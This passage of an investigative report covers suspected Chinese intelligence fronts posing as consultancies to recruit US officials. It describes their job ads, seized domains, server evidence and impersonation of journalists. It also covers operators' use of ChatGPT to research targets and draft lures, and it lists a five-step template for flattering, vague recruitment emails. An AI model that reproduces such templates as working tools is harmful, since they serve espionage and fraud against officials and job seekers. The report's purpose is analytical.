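| Evidence of success | None public | None in the ChatGPT accounts | Prosecutions and lost clearances | Seven recruits, some of them paid |

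### Job ads and cold emails

On February 6, 2025, soon after the Trump administration began mass layoffs of federal workers, an ad on Craigslist's Washington jobs board offered "Job Opportunities for Recently Laid-Off U.S. Government Employees". The ad led to Wavemax Innov, one of the Smiao companies, which claimed to be a research organization in Singapore. Wavemax's website appears to copy that of a New Jersey roofing company, according to FDD. Reuters went to the Singapore address and found a vacant field.

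Such sloppiness did not necessarily deter applicants. A LinkedIn ad for a "Geopolitical Consulting Advisor" at RiverMerge Strategies, another Smiao company, showed more than 200 applications.

The recruitment began before the layoffs, which gave recruiters a sales pitch and a larger pool of job seekers. News Made Clear's *CNN reports possible new website link in FBI inquiry* (2026) points out that the scheme behind the seized domains was already under way in 2024.

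Job ads save recruiters work because applicants approach them and send résumés listing where they have worked. According to the Five Eyes bulletin, recruiters rank these résumés by likely access to sensitive information. In virtual interviews, they may then ask about government contacts, or ask military applicants about their unit, home base or ship. Applicants expect questions like these. The VAGue Focus operators replied to strangers on X who had not approached them or sent résumés, and OpenAI reports no job ads from the operators.

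"Silver Lining Playbook" is closer to VAGue Focus because it also used cold outreach. Its users addressed emails to state-level US officials and to policy analysts in business and finance, inviting them to paid consultations. They asked ChatGPT to build each email from five parts:

1. Present Nimbus Hub as an authority on geopolitics, with a link to its website.
2. Flatter the recipients by citing their public-sector background as proof that they fit the role.
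3. Offer lucrative online work with performance bonuses and referral rewards, while staying vague about the work itself.
4. Reassure them that the work is relaxing and confidential and that payment will be on time.
5. Move them quickly to a video call on WhatsApp, Zoom or Teams.

These users used ChatGPT to research possible targets and write to them, whereas in VAGue Focus it only translated the outreach. One user uploaded screenshots of the LinkedIn profile of an American in Shanghai and asked for an email tailored to that person's experience. The users also asked ChatGPT to rank states by their concentration of federal agencies and officials, and to describe the interests of hosts at Voice of America, the US government's international broadcaster. Its answers came from public sources.

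### Faces, photographs and filler text

One Nimbus Hub user wanted to install FaceFusion, a program that swaps faces in images and video, and asked about its live mode. The user claimed to be a novice programmer and uploaded a screenshot of the computer's specifications. ChatGPT gave instructions based on FaceFusion's public documentation.

OpenAI does not say what the live mode was for, but the email template, which ended with a video call, suggests it was for impersonating Nimbus Hub's supposed staff. The company's website had a page of these people, some of whom also had LinkedIn profiles, and anyone who took the call as one of them would have needed to look like that person. No one has shown that the user got the program working or used it on a target.

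The Justice Department said the people behind the seized domains used AI-generated photographs. *FBI seizes over a dozen websites*, Lybrand's CNN story on the FBI's affidavit (the sworn statement supporting the seizures), reports that they used AI-generated videos too. A suspicious applicant can't use an image search to trace a generated portrait to a real person, as they might with a stolen one. The people behind the sites also stole real people's identities and copied photographs from real companies. One site carried testimonials attributed to Ron Burgundy and Brick Tamland, characters in the 2004 comedy *Anchorman*.

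The evidence of AI in the Smiao network is weaker. RiverMerge's website published short analyses of world events, which the detection tool ZeroGPT rated as highly likely to be AI-generated. Such tools make mistakes, and many real consultancies now publish AI-written filler. The Five Eyes bulletin describes recruitment from the first ad to the final payment without mentioning AI, and every step it describes was already possible in Yeo's time.

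### Did anyone supply information?

The evidence of success is firmer in some of these cases than in VAGue Focus. The affidavit behind the domain seizures lists seven unnamed people whom the recruiters hired through the sites, according to Lybrand. The recruiters wanted papers on subjects such as US-China relations, Iran and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, and pressed for exclusive or insider information. One recruit sent a report to a contact at a site called Rightinfo in 2024. It is unclear whether anyone handed over classified material.

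Seven recruits is a small number for at least 13 websites, the first of which dates from late 2023, and it is probably an undercount. An FBI official quoted by SOFX said tips came from targets who found it odd to be paid in cryptocurrency or through an unusual online system. Recruits who saw nothing odd had less reason to call the FBI. The Five Eyes bulletin says some people lost jobs or security clearances or faced prosecution for such work, but gives no numbers or names.

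OpenAI found no evidence in the "Silver Lining Playbook" ChatGPT accounts that any target replied, but someone using the Nimbus Hub name did get an American official on the phone. In December 2025, a man calling himself Chris Chen emailed an aide to the House committee that investigates threats from China. He offered $10,000 or more for phone calls every other week about the committee's work and US policy, with $2,000 in advance. The aide told his superiors, who had him keep talking while they recorded the calls. The New York Times reported the story in May 2026, and the House Select Committee on China (2026) reproduced part of it.

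Chen asked what people close to power thought of China's promise to buy American soybeans, and whether they had a "plan B" if China changed course on rare-earth minerals. The VAGue Focus operators were also interested in economic policy. The aide broke off contact at the end of February 2026 without taking any money, according to Taiwan's Central News Agency (2026), and the committee referred the matter to the FBI. Chen wrote again a few days later, after OpenAI had published its findings about Nimbus Hub.

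No public evidence shows that Chen was one of the ChatGPT users OpenAI banned, or that he used ChatGPT to write his emails. But his case is a reason to be cautious about OpenAI's finding that VAGue Focus had "limited success", because weeks of calls with a congressional aide can leave no trace in the ChatGPT accounts that OpenAI examines.

Other approaches began with modest requests. Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026) describes a former senior State Department officer who had a virtual job interview with a firm called Foresight and Strategy. The officer became suspicious when the firm then asked for a 1,000-word brief on US policy toward Venezuela that drew on conversations with State Department colleagues. Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon employee, told CNN about an approach in January 2025 from a supposed Malaysian think tank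 called MRDA. Bryant received $1,200 for a report and said it used only public information.

A report like Bryant's may have no intelligence value but still show whether someone will write for money. In Yeo's case, an Army officer at the Pentagon received $2,000 for a report on how the American withdrawal from Afghanistan would affect China. Chinese contacts then told Yeo to recruit the officer to provide classified information, but US authorities arrested Yeo first, according to The Washington Times.

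### What shared servers prove

CNN published an investigation into fake consulting firms on November 23, 2026. It interviewed 12 people the recruiters had contacted, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant (2026). International Business Times' *FBI Shut Down 13 Suspected Chinese Spy Websites* (2026) reports that the investigation found more than 100 suspicious websites beyond the 13 the FBI seized.

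That figure is about a year old and comes from FDD. In FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026), Max Lesser and Emmerson Overell write that FDD researchers had linked more than 100 suspicious domains through shared technical infrastructure and identified Nimbus Hub's site as one of them in November 2025. Lesser has cautioned that the list could contain false positives, according to News Made Clear. Nobody has shown that China directed all of the sites or that they all belonged to the scheme behind the FBI's seizures.

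Every website sits on a server with a numerical internet address. To compile such lists, investigators use historical records to see which sites shared an address, and when. Hosting companies often put many unrelated customers on the same server, so a shared address alone is weak evidence of a connection. The evidence is much stronger if the server holds only a handful of sites that also have other things in common.

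The Smiao network is a strong case of this kind because the technical links between its five companies are unlikely to be a coincidence. From December 2024 to March 2025, one server hosted all five companies' websites, and FDD found no unrelated sites on it. Four of the sites shared a security certificate, and an error message on the site of Dustrategy, a supposed headhunting firm, showed that the site was trying to access a database table called "tp_smiao".

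The new link that Lesser found for CNN is weaker. A site under the name Aspirify Consulting had shared an internet address with one of the seized domains for more than a year, and the two also had other infrastructure in common and overlapping email settings. This is a good reason to investigate Aspirify, but unrelated site owners who hired the same web designer could leave similar traces.

The servers are good evidence that the sites came from China and had a common builder, but they do not show who paid for the sites. Smiao appears to be a real web developer, who could have many kinds of customers. The case for an intelligence service behind the sites depends on the requests made on them. FDD calls the network a likely Chinese intelligence operation, partly because its tactics resemble those in earlier cases. Reuters could not determine whether the companies had links to the Chinese government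 or had recruited anyone.

Exposure hasn't stopped this kind of recruitment. FDD (2025) described Foresight and Strategy as bogus in September 2025, and the Venezuela request reported by Nextgov/FCW came late that year. FDD's *Suspicious Firms Still Seek Professionals With Military and Government Experience* (2026) reports another group of suspicious consulting sites, all registered in 2026, which its researchers found less than a month after the FBI's seizures. The lead came from the China specialist Bill Hayton, who had asked on X whether a Singapore-based firm approaching Western analysts was a front.

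### Fake journalists who want passwords

The people behind the *Tall Tales* campaign, one of whom posed as the editor Yi-Shan Chen, also impersonated ICIJ reporters. One impostor told a Taiwanese foreign ministry official that "headquarters", a word journalists generally don't use, had supplied the official's contact information. Researchers at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab found more than 100 domains, unrelated to FDD's list, that the attackers used to target the login details of at least a dozen people. The attackers' mistakes suggested that they had used AI to identify targets and generate messages with little oversight.

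In October 2026, the security company Proofpoint described hackers who impersonated AI policy experts, also to steal passwords. A clumsy automated message is less of a problem for a password thief than for someone trying to draw out information, who needs the target to keep talking.

In 2025, someone posing as John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, emailed government agencies and other institutions to ask for information about potential sanctions against China. Investigators linked the emails to a hacking group with ties to China's Ministry of State Security.

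### Denials, and who might be behind the firms

The Chinese government denies all of these allegations. Its embassy in Washington told Reuters in 2025 that China was unaware of the companies in the Smiao network. The embassy called the claims about Chen baseless and dismissed the allegations behind the domain seizures as "entirely fabricated" and "malicious slander". When CNN asked about its findings in November 2026, the embassy said it was unfamiliar with the case and opposed the promotion of a "Chinese spy" narrative. None of these statements addresses the technical evidence, and China would presumably deny running such firms even if it did run them.

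The people behind the seized websites have also denied that any foreign government was involved. Their denial is harder to dismiss because some of them may believe it. The FBI wrote in its affidavit that they acted "wittingly or unwittingly" for the Chinese government. The warrant was not a finding of guilt, since prosecutors needed only to show a judge probable cause to seize the domains.

Someone might work for such a firm without knowing much about it. A person listed as a RiverMerge employee told Reuters that an acquaintance from a networking event in China, whom he knew as "Eric", had asked him to promote the firm's job listings. He received $1,000 or $2,000 every two or three months for posting them.

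The official accounts also differ on which part of the Chinese state was responsible. The Five Eyes bulletin blames military intelligence, while the FBI's statements on the seizures refer only to China's intelligence services. Citizen Lab's Rebekah Brown thought MRDA, the think tank that paid Bryant, was likely connected to China, but she had no conclusive digital evidence of a government link. If contractors ran VAGue Focus, as FDD thinks, the bulletin makes the military another possible client.

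### No known link to VAGue Focus

No public evidence ties any of these cases to VAGue Focus. The operation's three fronts are not among the five Smiao companies or the 13 seized domains. OpenAI investigated both VAGue Focus and "Silver Lining Playbook" and could compare the account data, but its report on "Silver Lining Playbook" does not mention VAGue Focus. This is only weak evidence against a connection, because OpenAI does not publish everything it knows.

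Nimbus Hub's method resembled VAG's. Both were supposed consultancies outside mainland China that offered good money for views on US policy. Nimbus Hub's website was as carelessly made as VAG's and still contained Latin placeholder text. But using a fake consultancy to buy policy reports is too common a method to identify an operator, and anyone could have learned it from the court records in Yeo's case.

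One difference is that the VAGue Focus operators ran a supposed news outlet and posted commentary through X accounts, which none of the four disclosures describes. Another is that the developer comments in Dustrategy's source code are in Simplified Chinese, while VAG's menu label was in Traditional Chinese. A shared server, phone number or payment account would be stronger evidence of a connection than any of these comparisons, but nobody has published one.
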